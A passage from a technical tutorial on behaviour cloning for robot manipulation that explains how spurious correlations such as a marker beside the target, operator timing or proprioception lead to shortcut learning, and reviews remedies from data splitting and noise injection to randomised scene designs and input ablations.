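Agents did better when they learned from broader experience. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's attempts, got worse in the altered mazes as they settled into a routine. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored older attempts, did well in both versions if the store was large enough to keep their early wandering. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the icy maze. Random actions weren't enough in another task, in which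 an agent had learned to infer from its location that it already held a key.

These are toy environments, and Suau and colleagues make no claim about how often the effect occurs in realistic ones. But behaviour cloning starts with worse data than their agents had, because a practised expert does no early exploration. The demonstrations therefore cover a narrow range of situations unless somebody deliberately widens it.

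### Counting layouts and splitting the data

If the operator records 200 episodes of 60 steps, the training set has 12,000 pairs but only 200 independent layouts, because the block and the marker stay in place for the whole episode. The other 59 steps in each episode show how to move from different gripper positions, but they add no new positions of the marker relative to the block. The gap is wider in practice, as in Cowling's 200 demonstrations, which contain 102,792 frames.

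Even if the marker's position is independent of the block's, their correlation in a sample of $n$ layouts will typically be about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.07 for 200 layouts, whereas 12,000 independent pairs would give 0.009. A real scene contains many irrelevant things, and among 20 of them, the strongest chance correlation with the block's position is typically around 0.15 with 200 layouts and around 0.6 with 12 layouts.

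The same count applies to counterexamples. If the operator leaves the marker somewhere else in 2% of episodes, the data has 240 pairs that contradict the shortcut, but they come from only four layouts, which a large network might memorise.

Training and held-out data must therefore be split by episode. If an engineer instead holds out a random tenth of the pairs, almost every episode will have pairs in both sets, and about 99% of the held-out steps will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A policy that has memorised each layout will do well on this test. Cowling held out 25 whole demonstrations, sampled across all nine batches.

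Even a split by episode leaves the operator's habits in both the training and held-out sets. If four of 200 episodes are counterexamples to a habit, a held-out set of 20 episodes has about a 65% chance of containing none of them. Holding out a whole operator, room or recording session is a harder test, since habits may differ between these, but it still can't reveal a habit that everybody shares.

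### How many demonstrations, and how varied

Cowling trained ACT and π0.5 on 12 to 200 demonstrations and ran each version 40 times on the arm. The pretrained model, π0.5, did much better with few demonstrations, but ACT overtook it at 100.

| Successes in 40 rollouts | 12 demos | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 | 11 | 18 | 37 | 35 |
| π0.5 | 16 | 28 | 27 | 30 | 29 |

In the recordings, ACT trained on 12 demonstrations mostly closed its gripper away from the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 it rarely missed the ball or lost its grip.

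The flat parts of the table are hard to interpret because Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of data. With 200 demonstrations, π0.5 saw each frame only about twice, so it may have needed more training rather than fewer demonstrations. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations could also be due to chance. All ten test layouts were within the area that the demonstrations covered, so ACT's score of 37 out of 40 shows that it learned the task under familiar conditions, but not whether it learned a shortcut.

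Shi and colleagues drew three pretraining sets of equal size but different variety from a collection of over a million real-robot demonstrations. They then trained each resulting model further on the same demonstrations of four household tasks. The model pretrained on data from a tenth of the scenes scored an average of 0.33 out of 1. The model pretrained on a tenth of the tasks, chosen for their relevance to the final four, averaged 0.36. The model pretrained on a tenth of the episodes from every task averaged 0.46, even though fewer of those episodes contained the skills that the final tasks needed. Variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills when the researchers added visual distractions or changed the objects and surroundings. This would be expected if models pretrained on few scenes rely on features of those scenes, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

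### Consistency against variation

Zhu and colleagues found that variety in demonstrations can also harm a policy's performance. Their task was to turn a large cylinder by 180° with two robot arms, which requires letting go and grasping again several times. One planner grew a search tree by trying random intermediate goals, which produced meandering demonstrations that sometimes moved the cylinder away from its target. The other moved greedily towards the target and changed its grasp only when an arm reached its joint limits. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained on the random planner's data succeeded in 44% of simulated trials, compared with 99% for the greedy planner's data. With 5,000 demonstrations, the figures were 84% and 100%. The random planner's data led to worse policies despite covering slightly more of the possible states.

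A policy learns the expert's response from examples near the current state. If the expert does something different each time, a few examples aren't enough to learn that response. The case for consistency is therefore strongest when data is scarce, and the narrowing gap fits this.

But consistency can leave gaps in the data, as it did in the same group's second task, turning a cube in a robot hand. The planner used a fixed set of grasps and standard rotations. The most common failure on the real hand was that the cube landed in a position missing from the data and the policy couldn't recover. Zhu and colleagues also preferred demonstrations in which the arms change their grasp at similar points in the episode, since this gives the policy more examples of each change. That makes learning easier, but it also means elapsed time predicts when to let go, which is the regularity that Suau and colleagues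 warn about.

The two sets of results are compatible if we separate variety in the situations from variety in the expert's responses. Good demonstrations have a high entropy $H(o)$, so the policy is trained on many different observations, and a low conditional entropy $H(a \mid o)$, so the expert does much the same thing whenever the same observation recurs. A random planner raises both entropies, whereas moving the block, the marker and the gripper's starting position raises only $H(o)$.

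Shi and colleagues also distinguish differences in path from differences in speed. If two operators follow the same path to a cup but one moves twice as fast, a policy that predicts a fixed number of future steps gets two different targets for the same image. Converting all demonstrations to one speed would spoil tasks such as inserting a plug, which need slow stretches. Instead, they trained a small network to predict the usual speed from the camera images, and stretched or compressed each target to match. Using the adjusted data throughout training raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data would have. They recommend keeping the differences in path, which may be useful alternatives, but didn't test removing them.

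### Adding noise during collection

Disturbing the robot and letting the expert respond can widen the range of states in the demonstrations without making the expert act erratically. For example, the expert commands a movement of 1 cm to the left, the software adds a random error, and the gripper ends up slightly off course. The expert's next command corrects the error, so the demonstration includes a recovery.

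*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for choosing the size of the errors to inject into demonstrations. The method trains a policy on the first demonstrations, measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's, and injects noise with the same pattern into the next round, scaled to the error expected of the final policy. In one dimension, the noise variance before scaling is the policy's average squared error. The expert therefore demonstrates how to recover from the kind of mistakes the policy will make. When four people used the method to teach a robot to grasp objects in clutter, the policies did 62% better on average than with ordinary behaviour cloning. In simulated walking tasks, the method matched DAgger without letting a half-trained policy control the robot, as DAgger does to collect states for the expert to label.

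Laskey and colleagues note that injecting noise doesn't help if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Their analysis also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of human experts. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) extended the approach to more flexible policies.

More recent work suggests that the repeated adjustment may be unnecessary. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) chose one noise level in advance, collected all the data in a single round and performed about as well as DAgger and DART in simulated locomotion. The robot executes the noisy action, but the log must store the action the expert intended. With strong noise, training on the intended actions improved performance, while training on the noisy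 ones was catastrophic. Some episodes should also be free of noise, because disturbed rollouts drift from the expert's normal path.

For an equal mix of clean and noisy episodes, Zhang and colleagues proved that the policy's total deviation from the expert's path is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,J$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $J$ is the policy's prediction error on the mixed data. The bound grows with the length of the episode, but not exponentially as in the worst cases of Simchowitz and colleagues. It holds only up to a certain noise level, for experts that can recover from small disturbances and for policies and physics that are smooth. Zhang and colleagues add that equal noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

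This kind of noise weakens shortcuts based on elapsed time or arm posture, because a disturbed arm is no longer in the same place at the same step of every episode. It does little to weaken a shortcut based on the marker. The noise moves the gripper but leaves the block and marker side by side, so every correction the operator makes towards the block is also a correction towards the marker.

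## Randomising environments so that features vary independently

To break the link between the marker and the block, the operator has to move one relative to the other. The simplest way is to set the marker's position with a random number generator before each episode. The same method works for anything else in the scene that the policy can observe and the expert ignores.

### Listing the factors and drawing their values

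A factor is anything about a scene that can differ between episodes. Xie, Lee and colleagues built a simulator with eleven factors for *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023): lighting; object position, size, shape and texture; table and background texture; table and camera position; the arm's starting pose; and distractors, which are objects the robot should ignore. The list for the reaching task can be shorter, but it should include the gripper's starting point, which so far has always been the centre of the table.

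Each factor needs a set of values and a rule for drawing from it. Xie and colleagues drew textures from 162 images and brightness levels from a continuous range. They trained on half the images and kept the other half to test how well policies performed on unfamiliar textures.

How widely to vary a feature depends on the task. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) varied eight factors in simulation. When the robot was putting a toy tomato on a plate, they moved the tomato by up to 20 cm in each direction and the camera by up to 10 cm. When it was pushing a peg into a hole, which takes much more precision, they moved the peg by up to 4 cm and the camera by up to 2.5 cm.

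Each factor also needs its own random draw. If a program uses one random number to set both the lamp's brightness and the block's position, each looks random on its own, but the brightness predicts the position. Rejecting awkward layouts can also create a correlation, though a weaker one. Suppose the program draws the positions of the block and the marker independently from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and draws again whenever the two are within 3 cm of each other. The positions in the remaining layouts have a correlation of about −0.09, because the program discarded layouts where they were close.

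### Range and independence

The range of a factor is how widely it varies. Two factors are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't help you predict the other. Only independence breaks a correlation between factors, although people often treat both range and independence as "diversity".

Suppose the operator starts using twice as much of the table, so that a typical block lies 20 cm from the centre, but still leaves the marker beside the block. Solving the regression again gives weights of 0.20 for the measured block and 0.80 for the marker, almost the same as before, so the policy relies on the marker just as much. When the marker lies elsewhere on the larger area, the policy's typical miss roughly doubles, from 11 cm to 23 cm. Xing and colleagues found that extra camera viewpoints can likewise hurt a policy when each viewpoint comes with its own task.

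If the marker is glued to the table, its position is constant, so it can't help the regression predict the expert's actions. But the recordings then don't show how the policy should act when the marker is somewhere else, and a neural network may do anything in that case.

This second problem, a lack of range, can be serious even without a shortcut. Xie and colleagues tested a real robot policy trained on over 115,000 demonstrations, all with the same camera orientation. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials under familiar conditions and in 45.8% after they turned the camera. New table textures reduced success to 52.8%, but new backgrounds only to 88.9%, probably because the recordings already contained many backgrounds but only three tables. In simulation, the largest drop from changing a single factor shrank from 40 percentage points to under 10 when they raised the number of training environments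 from 5 to 100.

They also changed two factors at once. Combining new distractors with a new table texture gave 50.0%, about the same as the new texture alone, and in simulation 16 of 21 pairs of factors were within 6% of the result for the harder factor alone. They conclude that researchers can mostly work on factors one at a time. But their simulator sampled each factor independently, so the conclusion doesn't cover data in which two factors always vary together.

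### Placing the marker at random

Now suppose the operator places the marker at random in a fraction $q$ of the episodes, with the same spread as before, and beside the block in the rest. The marker's variance stays at 1.01. Its covariance with the block's position falls from 1 to $1-q$, because the random placements contribute nothing on average. The same goes for its covariance with the measured block and with the operator's movement. The two equations for the weights become

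$$1.04\,w_b + (1-q)\,w_m = 1, \qquad (1-q)\,w_b + 1.01\,w_m = 1-q$$

and their solution is

$$w_b = \frac{1.01-(1-q)^2}{1.0504-(1-q)^2}, \qquad w_m = \frac{0.04\,(1-q)}{1.0504-(1-q)^2}$$

For $q = 0.1$, this gives $w_b = 0.200/0.2404 \approx 0.83$ and $w_m = 0.036/0.2404 \approx 0.15$. Calculated as before, the error with an independently placed marker is $0.028 + 0.028 + 0.023 = 0.079$.

| Fraction of episodes with a random marker | Weight on measured block | Weight on marker | Error, marker beside block | Error, marker placed independently |
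|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.008 | 1.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The marker's weight falls so quickly because large misses dominate the squared error. A randomly placed marker typically lies 14 cm from the block, while a carefully placed one lies 1 cm away. Averaged over all episodes, the squared distance between marker and block is $0.01 + 2q$. The two inputs get equal weights when this equals the sensor's error variance of 0.04, which happens when $q$ is 1.5%, or three episodes in a set of 200 demonstrations.

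Three counterexamples may not be enough for a neural network, because it could memorise them. The network could also learn the cautious rule described earlier, which uses the marker only when the marker is close to the measured block. With $q = 0.1$ this rule has an average training error of about 0.015, against 0.033 for the linear rule, so training now favours the cautious rule. A policy that learns it still uses the marker but no longer follows it across the table. The marker carries no information only when $q = 1$, and the best policy is then the one that never receives the marker's position.

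### Correlations that arise by chance

Random draws still leave chance correlations, which can be strong when there are few layouts. Suppose there are 25 layouts and a factor has nothing to do with the operator's action. To find how often the two will correlate above 0.4 or below −0.4, we can use the standard test statistic

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.4\sqrt{\frac{23}{0.84}} \approx 2.09$$

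If the values are normally distributed, an unrelated factor exceeds this in either direction 4.76% of the time. With 20 such factors varying independently, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9524^{20}$, or about 62%. This chance falls to about 8% with 50 layouts and to less than one in a million with 200.

This does more harm when the policy measures the causal feature less accurately. In the reaching task, an irrelevant factor that correlates with the block's position at 0.4 would get a weight of only about 0.02, because the sensor already provides nearly all the information about that position. If the sensor's error were as large as the spread of the block's positions, the weight would be about 0.22. Small datasets are therefore riskiest when the object is hard to see.

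The operator can reduce or remove a chance correlation before recording. They can generate several complete lists of layouts and use the one with the weakest correlations. They can also use every block position twice, with the marker once at $m$ and once at $-m$. The products of the two positions then cancel in pairs, so the correlation is exactly zero, but the same number of episodes covers half as many block positions.

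### When there are too many combinations

Recording every combination of factor values guarantees independence, but $N$ factors with $k$ values each have $k^N$ combinations. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares designs that take less effort. It measures effort by the number of factor changes, so replacing both the fork and the tablecloth counts as two.

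| Design | How the operator changes the scene | Scenes needed for 5 factors with 4 values each |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Covers every combination | 1,024 |
| Random | Draws all factors again each time | Any number |
| L | Changes one factor from a base scene, then restores it | 16 |
| Stair | Changes one factor at a time and keeps earlier changes | 16 |
| Diagonal | Changes every factor to an unused value | 4 |

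In simulated tests with two factors of ten values each, the L, stair and diagonal designs performed nearly as well as the complete grid, with 20 factor changes instead of 100. With five factors, only the stair design did substantially better than random draws.

They then trained a real arm to put a fork in a container, using 160 demonstrations per design from a single kitchen plus a large existing robot dataset. With the L design, the policy succeeded in 59 of 90 trials with unseen pairs of values, compared with 22 when all 160 demonstrations showed one unchanging scene. In two other kitchens, the stair design led to 31 successes in 40 trials, the L design to 24 and the unchanging scene to 1. Without the existing dataset, the L policy succeeded in only 28 of the 90 trials with unseen pairs, and the stair policy failed every trial in the new kitchens.

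The L policy succeeded in 8 of 9 trials on unseen pairs of fork type and table texture, but in only 2 of 9 on unseen pairs of fork position and table height. Position and height both change how the arm must move, so a new combination requires a grasp that no demonstration contains. An operator with time to demonstrate some extra combinations should prioritise factors like these.

Designs that cover only some combinations of values rely on the policy to generalise to the rest, and some of them leave strong correlations in the data. Suppose the block and the marker can each occupy eleven positions from left to right, with the same overall spread as before. An operator who follows the stair in order moves the block one step to the right, then the marker, and keeps alternating. The marker is never more than one step from the block, so their positions have a correlation of 0.99, and the marker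 still gets a weight of about 0.6. Gao and colleagues drew their values in random order, which avoids this steady movement to the right, but each value of one factor still appeared with only about two values of the other.

The L design does better here. If the base position is at the centre, the block or the marker is at its average position in every episode, so the correlation is zero. If the base position is at one end, the correlation is −0.6. A sensible compromise is to draw the block and any suspected shortcut feature independently in every episode, and to use a design that takes less effort for the other factors.

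In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the words in an instruction, such as those giving a bun's colour and the place to take it from. Their "V" design combines the diagonal and its neighbouring cells with extra examples of whichever factor policies tend to neglect. With 100 demonstrations on a real arm, policies trained on V succeeded in 54% of trials on the bun task, compared with 38% for random draws and 23% for L. Each figure comes from only 48 trials, so one gap of this size could be chance, but V led in all four real-robot comparisons. It also beat the complete grid at 100 demonstrations, presumably because the grid left only about six demonstrations for each combination. In one simulated test that varied verbs and sizes, however, random draws led to 68% success and V to 51%.

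### How many environments

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how performance grows with the number of places and objects in the data. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, always with rooms or objects absent from training. They scored each stage of a task and scaled the total so that a perfect performance is 1. The shortfall from 1 followed a rough power law

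$$1 - \text{score} = \beta X^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

where $X$ is the number of training rooms, objects, or room-object pairs. For putting a mouse on its pad, the score was 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191. That is a long extrapolation from six data points, which they have not tested.

By contrast, collecting more demonstrations stopped improving performance at about 50 per room-object pair, or 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms, with one object per room. This produced success rates between 85% and 92.5% on four tasks. For two of those tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

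In this recipe each object appears in only one room, so the room and the object are completely dependent. This does no obvious harm, because the task is the same in every room and the object's position varies within each room, so the room doesn't predict where the policy should reach. If the mouse had always been on the left in one room and on the right in another, the room would have become a spurious feature.

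### Choosing what to vary next

A policy may already handle variation in some factors, so collecting more demonstrations that vary them is wasted effort. Zha and colleagues estimate which factors most need more data. For a given pair of factors, they remove the demonstrations that vary them, add these back in a few steps, and train and test a policy at each step. They fit a power law to the results to predict how much further demonstrations would help, then devote the data-collection budget to the pair with the largest predicted gain.

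With 100 extra demonstrations, this gave an average success rate of 67% over five simulated tasks, against 55% for an equal split between factors. On real robots, the advantage over other methods was up to 26 percentage points. But the gains from one pair are limited. On the peg task, when 500 demonstrations were added to an initial 480, the equal split did better, with 63% against 57%.

D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, avoid the repeated training and testing. They take an observation from a demonstration and alter something that shouldn't affect the action, such as the lighting or the tablecloth. They then run the trained policy on both versions and measure how much its output changes. Averaged over a set of time steps $T$, this "action drift" is

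$$d = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \big\lVert N(a_t^{\text{altered}}) - N(a_t^{\text{clean}}) \big\rVert$$

where $N$ puts the different parts of an action on a common scale. In the reaching task, the engineer would shift only the marker by 10 cm. The policy trained without random markers would change its command by 7.9 cm, and the one trained with $q = 0.5$ by 0.25 cm. The altered observation and the original action also make a new training pair.

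D'urso and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with cubes. Their policies succeeded in at least 90% of normal trials but in only about 30% across 22 altered conditions. Conditions with more drift also had more failures, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95. Choosing only the examples with the most drift tends to select the same weakness repeatedly, so they selected examples that changed the policy's output in different ways. On the first task, further training with 20 of these raised success under altered conditions to 96%, against 74% for the 20 with the most drift and 56% for 20 random ones. On the second, 30 selected examples raised it to 76%, against 60% for random ones. Much larger random sets did better still, so the method mainly reduces the amount of data needed.

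Repairing a single factor left at least one condition in which the policy always failed. The method also can't find a weakness to a change that nobody thought to try, and all the tests were in simulation. It is still attractive for marker-like shortcuts because it directly measures whether the policy responds to something the expert would ignore.

### Checking what actually varied

Scenes may not vary as their configuration file specifies. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, found such a mismatch in LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In each task the robot must put a different grocery item in a basket. According to the task files, the item's starting position should vary within a 5 by 5 cm square. In the start states supplied for testing, the positions span at most 1.9 cm, and in six of the ten tasks the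 item always starts at the same point. The three other LIBERO task sets they checked do use their specified regions.

With so little variation, the task's name is nearly enough to determine where to reach. To test whether this matters, Allada and colleagues built a controller that receives no image and moves to the item's average position in the given task. On the task with the alphabet soup, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When they drew the soup's position from the declared square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. When they gave it the soup's true position, it succeeded in all 30 of these new trials, so the new positions were not harder to reach.

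This experiment covers only one task and a hand-written controller. A learned component for choosing the target also did worse on the new positions, with 13 successes instead of 19, but that difference could be chance or ordinary distribution shift. Nobody has shown that trained policies exploit the defect. The result still means that a high score on this task is poor evidence that a policy can locate the soup.

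The check needs no robot and no training. For each object, Allada and colleagues compute the radius of the smallest circle that contains all its starting positions. An engineer can do the same for a set of demonstrations, but should also compute the correlations between factors, since the block and the marker could each have a large radius and still always move together. Both calculations should use only the recordings that remain after filtering, because deleting failures can change the results.

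### What randomisation costs

Moving the marker adds a few seconds to each reset and requires no additional demonstrations, but it can make the policy less precise. If the marker stays beside the block during deployment, the policy trained with randomly placed markers typically misses by 2 cm instead of 0.9 cm. A better sensor would restore that precision without bringing the shortcut back.

Varying places and objects takes more work. Lin and colleagues' recipe uses 1,600 demonstrations for a single task, whereas Cowling needed about 100 for an arm to pick up a ball reliably in one familiar area. Generating images takes less work than recording new demonstrations, but Tong and colleagues warn that too many generated images can dilute the real demonstrations and make training unstable, so they tune the proportion of generated data.

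Some factors may not be worth varying. Zha and colleagues dropped background as a factor from their real-robot experiments because it had a negligible effect, and Xing and colleagues advise holding unimportant or inconvenient factors fixed while varying the rest systematically. This is reasonable for the position of a camera bolted to the robot, but riskier for light from a window, which can change after the data is collected.

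## Choosing the inputs in the observation vector

Deleting the marker's position from the observation vector before training removes that shortcut. Most other inputs are harder to judge, because the task needs them but they also carry information that correlates with the expert's actions without causing them.

### What each input is for

| Input | What the task needs it for | Spurious signal it can carry |
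|---|---|---|
| Object poses | Where to reach, how to grasp | Positions of objects the expert ignores |
| Scene camera | Finding objects and obstacles | Clutter, lighting and background |
| Wrist camera | Lining up the fingers with the object | Whatever usually lies beside the target |
| Joint positions | Working out the next movement, avoiding joint limits | Progress through the usual path |
| Velocities | Controlling fast or heavy movements | The previous command |
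| Gripper state | Whether the fingers are open or hold something | The stage of the task |
| Contact forces | Pressing, inserting, noticing a slip | The expert's own push |
| Clock or step count | Real waiting times, such as heating | The expert's usual timing |
| Task label | Choosing between tasks that share a scene | Objects or places that always go with a label |

The resolution of an input can matter as much as whether it is included. If the software records only whether the gripper is open or closed, a closed gripper gives the same reading whether it holds a 4 cm block or nothing. If the software records the distance between the fingers instead, the readings are 4 cm and zero. The policy could then learn to try again after an empty grasp, provided some demonstrations include one.

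Force readings can mislead a policy just as the dashboard brake light can. When an operator wipes a table, the sensor registers a force because the operator is pushing down. A policy that learns to push only when the sensor registers a force may hover above the table, since there is no force until it pushes.

A task label may be redundant in the recordings. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) removed the instruction from a VLA and tested it on the LIBERO task sets. Success fell sharply only on LIBERO-Goal, from 96.8% to 8.8%, because all the tasks in that set share a scene. In the other sets, the scene largely identifies the task, so a high score there doesn't show that a policy follows instructions.

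*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested what each of two cameras contributes by hiding parts of a simulated scene from one camera at a time. It used versions of the VLAs π0.5 and GR00T that received no proprioception. Hiding all objects from the scene camera reduced success from about 95% to between 36% and 57%. Hiding the robot's fingers from the wrist camera reduced it to 25% for π0.5 and 13% for GR00T, while hiding them from the scene camera made little difference. These policies evidently used the images to locate the gripper as well as the objects. Removing the joint readings therefore doesn't remove all information about the arm's posture, and a policy can still learn a shortcut based on posture from the images.

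### How the arm's position reveals the object's

The gripper's position is a causal feature in the reaching task, but it also indicates where the block is, because within a few steps of a demonstration the operator has already moved the gripper partway towards it. A policy with a noisy block sensor can use the gripper's position to infer the block's location, much as it used the marker.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured this effect in two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and moving a can. Each had 200 human demonstrations, and Malili added random errors to the object's recorded position. If the arm's state alone gives the object's position with error variance $V$, and the sensor has error variance $s^2$, the best weight on the sensor is

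$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

The same formula applies to the marker. The marker alone gives the block's position with an error variance of 0.0099, and the sensor's error variance is 0.04, so $\alpha = 0.0099/0.0499 \approx 0.20$, which matches the regression's weight on the measured block position.

With a sensor error of 12 mm, diffusion policies on the nut task responded to the measured position only 23% as strongly as policies trained without sensor error. A linear model of the demonstrations predicted 86%. That model could infer the nut's position from the arm to within about 30 mm, but the policies behaved as if they could infer it to within about 7 mm. More data reduced the effect in a plain neural network, whose weight on the sensor rose from 0.36 with 50 demonstrations to 0.60 with 200.

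Once the policy controls the robot, it determines the arm's position, so that position is no longer independent evidence about the object. Malili shifted the sensor reading by 1 cm for whole episodes and found that the aim of all 24 noise-trained policies moved further than their weights on the sensor would suggest. Even with perfect readings, the success rate of the diffusion policies on the can task fell from 100% when trained without noise to 88%, 65% and 22% when trained with errors of 6, 12 and 24 mm. A low weight on the sensor predicted this failure, but the experiments don't separate its effect from other effects of training with noise.

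### Ablations of proprioception

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether adding proprioception helps a policy. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* counts the 2021 study behind robomimic, a benchmark built on human demonstrations, among those that found it helped little or even hurt. In 2024, the developers of Octo, a generalist robot policy, remarked that policies trained with proprioception seemed generally worse than policies using images alone, and suggested causal confusion as the reason.

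The 2026 paper repeated the comparison on eight simulated tasks, with the objects in random positions and the gripper always starting in the same place. Adding proprioception lowered average success from 73% to 63%. It also made a fine-tuned Octo worse on all four tasks tested. To find out when proprioception hurt performance, the researchers ran an image-only policy on an assembly task and substituted commands from the policy with proprioception for ten steps at a time. This did little harm while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably lowered success when the robot had to locate its target.

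Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, showed more directly that a single reading can cause failure. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to put a pen in a holder, using demonstrations with the table at 80 cm. The model succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. When they corrected the gripper's height reading for the change in table height, the model succeeded in all 60 trials at the new heights. In the demonstrations, the gripper's height above the floor had always indicated its distance from the table.

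Other remedies worked less well. When random errors of up to 5 cm were added to the height reading during training, the policy succeeded in 24 of 30 trials at the lower table but only 11 at the higher one. In a setup with two wide-angle wrist cameras, demonstrations at ten heights from 75 to 84 cm raised success at 72 and 90 cm to only 12%, while a policy without proprioception reached 98% with the same cameras. When Zhao and colleagues moved the pen holder sideways instead, the policy without proprioception succeeded in 58% of trials. Removing the overhead camera as well raised this to 100%. The overhead image changes when the holder moves, but the image from a wrist camera is much the same once the gripper reaches the holder.

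These results depend on the policy commanding movements relative to the gripper's current pose, and on the cameras showing everything the task requires. Policies without proprioception failed every trial in a new layout when their actions were absolute positions or joint angles. Zhao and colleagues also warn that image-only policies may need more training after the robot and table are moved to a new background.

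Several later studies disagree about the effect of removing proprioception, even on the same benchmarks. *Let It Be Simple* found that a policy without it failed on most LIBERO tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found no loss there. *ReViP* (2026) also reports lower success on all four LIBERO sets with proprioception masked. On RoboTwin, a suite of simulated two-armed tasks, *Qwen-VLA* (2026) found that proprioception hardly mattered, while *SLA* (2026) found that always including it did considerable harm.

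| Study and test | Success with proprioception | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, pen task at new table heights | 0% | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues, LIBERO | 94% | 95% |
| *Let It Be Simple*, LIBERO | 95% | 25% |
| Suh and colleagues, π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial | 95% | 95% |
| *SLA*, RoboTwin | 38% | 57% |
| *Qwen-VLA*, RoboTwin | At most 1.3 points higher | Baseline |

The results disagree partly because the tests change different things. Removing proprioception helps most when the layout differs from the demonstrations, so a benchmark that repeats the training layouts can't show that benefit. This doesn't explain why results differ within LIBERO or RoboTwin. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) notes that the studies use different pretrained models, data and test procedures. The models also receive the readings differently. For example,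 π0.5 turns them into text in its prompt, while GR00T N1 passes them straight to the component that generates actions.

The failures in *Let It Be Simple* also show why held-out loss isn't enough to decide which inputs to include. On recorded demonstrations, the policy without proprioception was as accurate as the full policy, and it failed only when it controlled the robot. *Let It Be Simple* also restarted failed episodes from just before the grasp. The full policy succeeded in 94% of them, and the policy without proprioception in only 6%.

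Proprioception can also help a policy keep working when a camera fails. Suh and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera after the gripper had closed. With proprioception, π0.5 still succeeded in 77% of episodes and dropped the object in 4%. Without it, π0.5 succeeded in 20% and dropped the object in 29%. In another test, a real arm had to put a block in a bowl with the scene camera blacked out throughout. The policy with proprioception succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the policy without it succeeded in none.

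Limiting the policy's reliance on proprioception may therefore work better than removing proprioception. *SLA* hid the proprioceptive readings in a random 25% of training samples and reached 79% success, compared with 38% when they were always present. Success was 54% when the readings were hidden in 50% of samples and 62% when they were hidden in 75%, so 25% may not be a reliable optimum. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* instead made smaller updates to the part of the network that processes proprioception, but only around moments when the robot's motion changes. This raised average success on its eight simulated tasks to 81%, compared with 73% for the image-only policy.

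### When the expert knows more than the policy

Designers can also remove too many inputs. If the policy lacks information that the expert used, it learns to rely on whatever else predicts the expert's action.

Research on causal imitation often uses the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a motorway. Drivers brake when the brake lights of the car in front come on, but the footage doesn't show those lights. Suppose the car in front brakes half the time in heavy traffic, and the driver behind always responds correctly. A policy with no input related to the lights can only brake at random, so it is right 50% of the time.

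Suppose the drone can also see a car in the next lane, whose braking matches that of the car in front 90% of the time. A policy that copies the driver's probabilities will brake in 90% of the cases where the neighbouring car brakes and in 10% of the others, so it acts correctly with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Always choosing the more likely action would raise that probability to 0.9. More footage won't raise either figure. On a road where the two lanes brake independently, both policies are right only half the time.

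Bareinboim and colleagues give a complete graphical condition for when behaviour cloning can match an expert's performance. A simpler sufficient condition is that there are no unobserved confounders, meaning that nothing missing from the observation vector influences both the expert's action and how well that action turns out. Leaving out the brake lights violates this condition because they make the driver brake and also make braking the right thing to do. Leaving out an operator's mood would usually be harmless. Mood may affect the path of the arm, but if every path reaches the block, the policy doesn't need mood as an input.

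The reaching task also breaks the condition, since the operator sees the block's exact position and the policy doesn't. A better sensor would remove this difference. Alternatively, the operator can steer while looking only at the policy's camera images. This makes demonstrating harder, but the recordings then show how to act with limited information, for instance by moving the arm to get a better view.

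An expert that knows where an object is has no reason to feel around for it, so its demonstrations contain no searching to imitate. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to handle objects such as a football and a suitcase without cameras, using only proprioception. Policies trained to imitate an expert with more information struggled before the robot touched the object, when its joint readings gave no information about the object's location. Policies trained blind from the start did better.

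### Remove, coarsen, randomise, mask or keep

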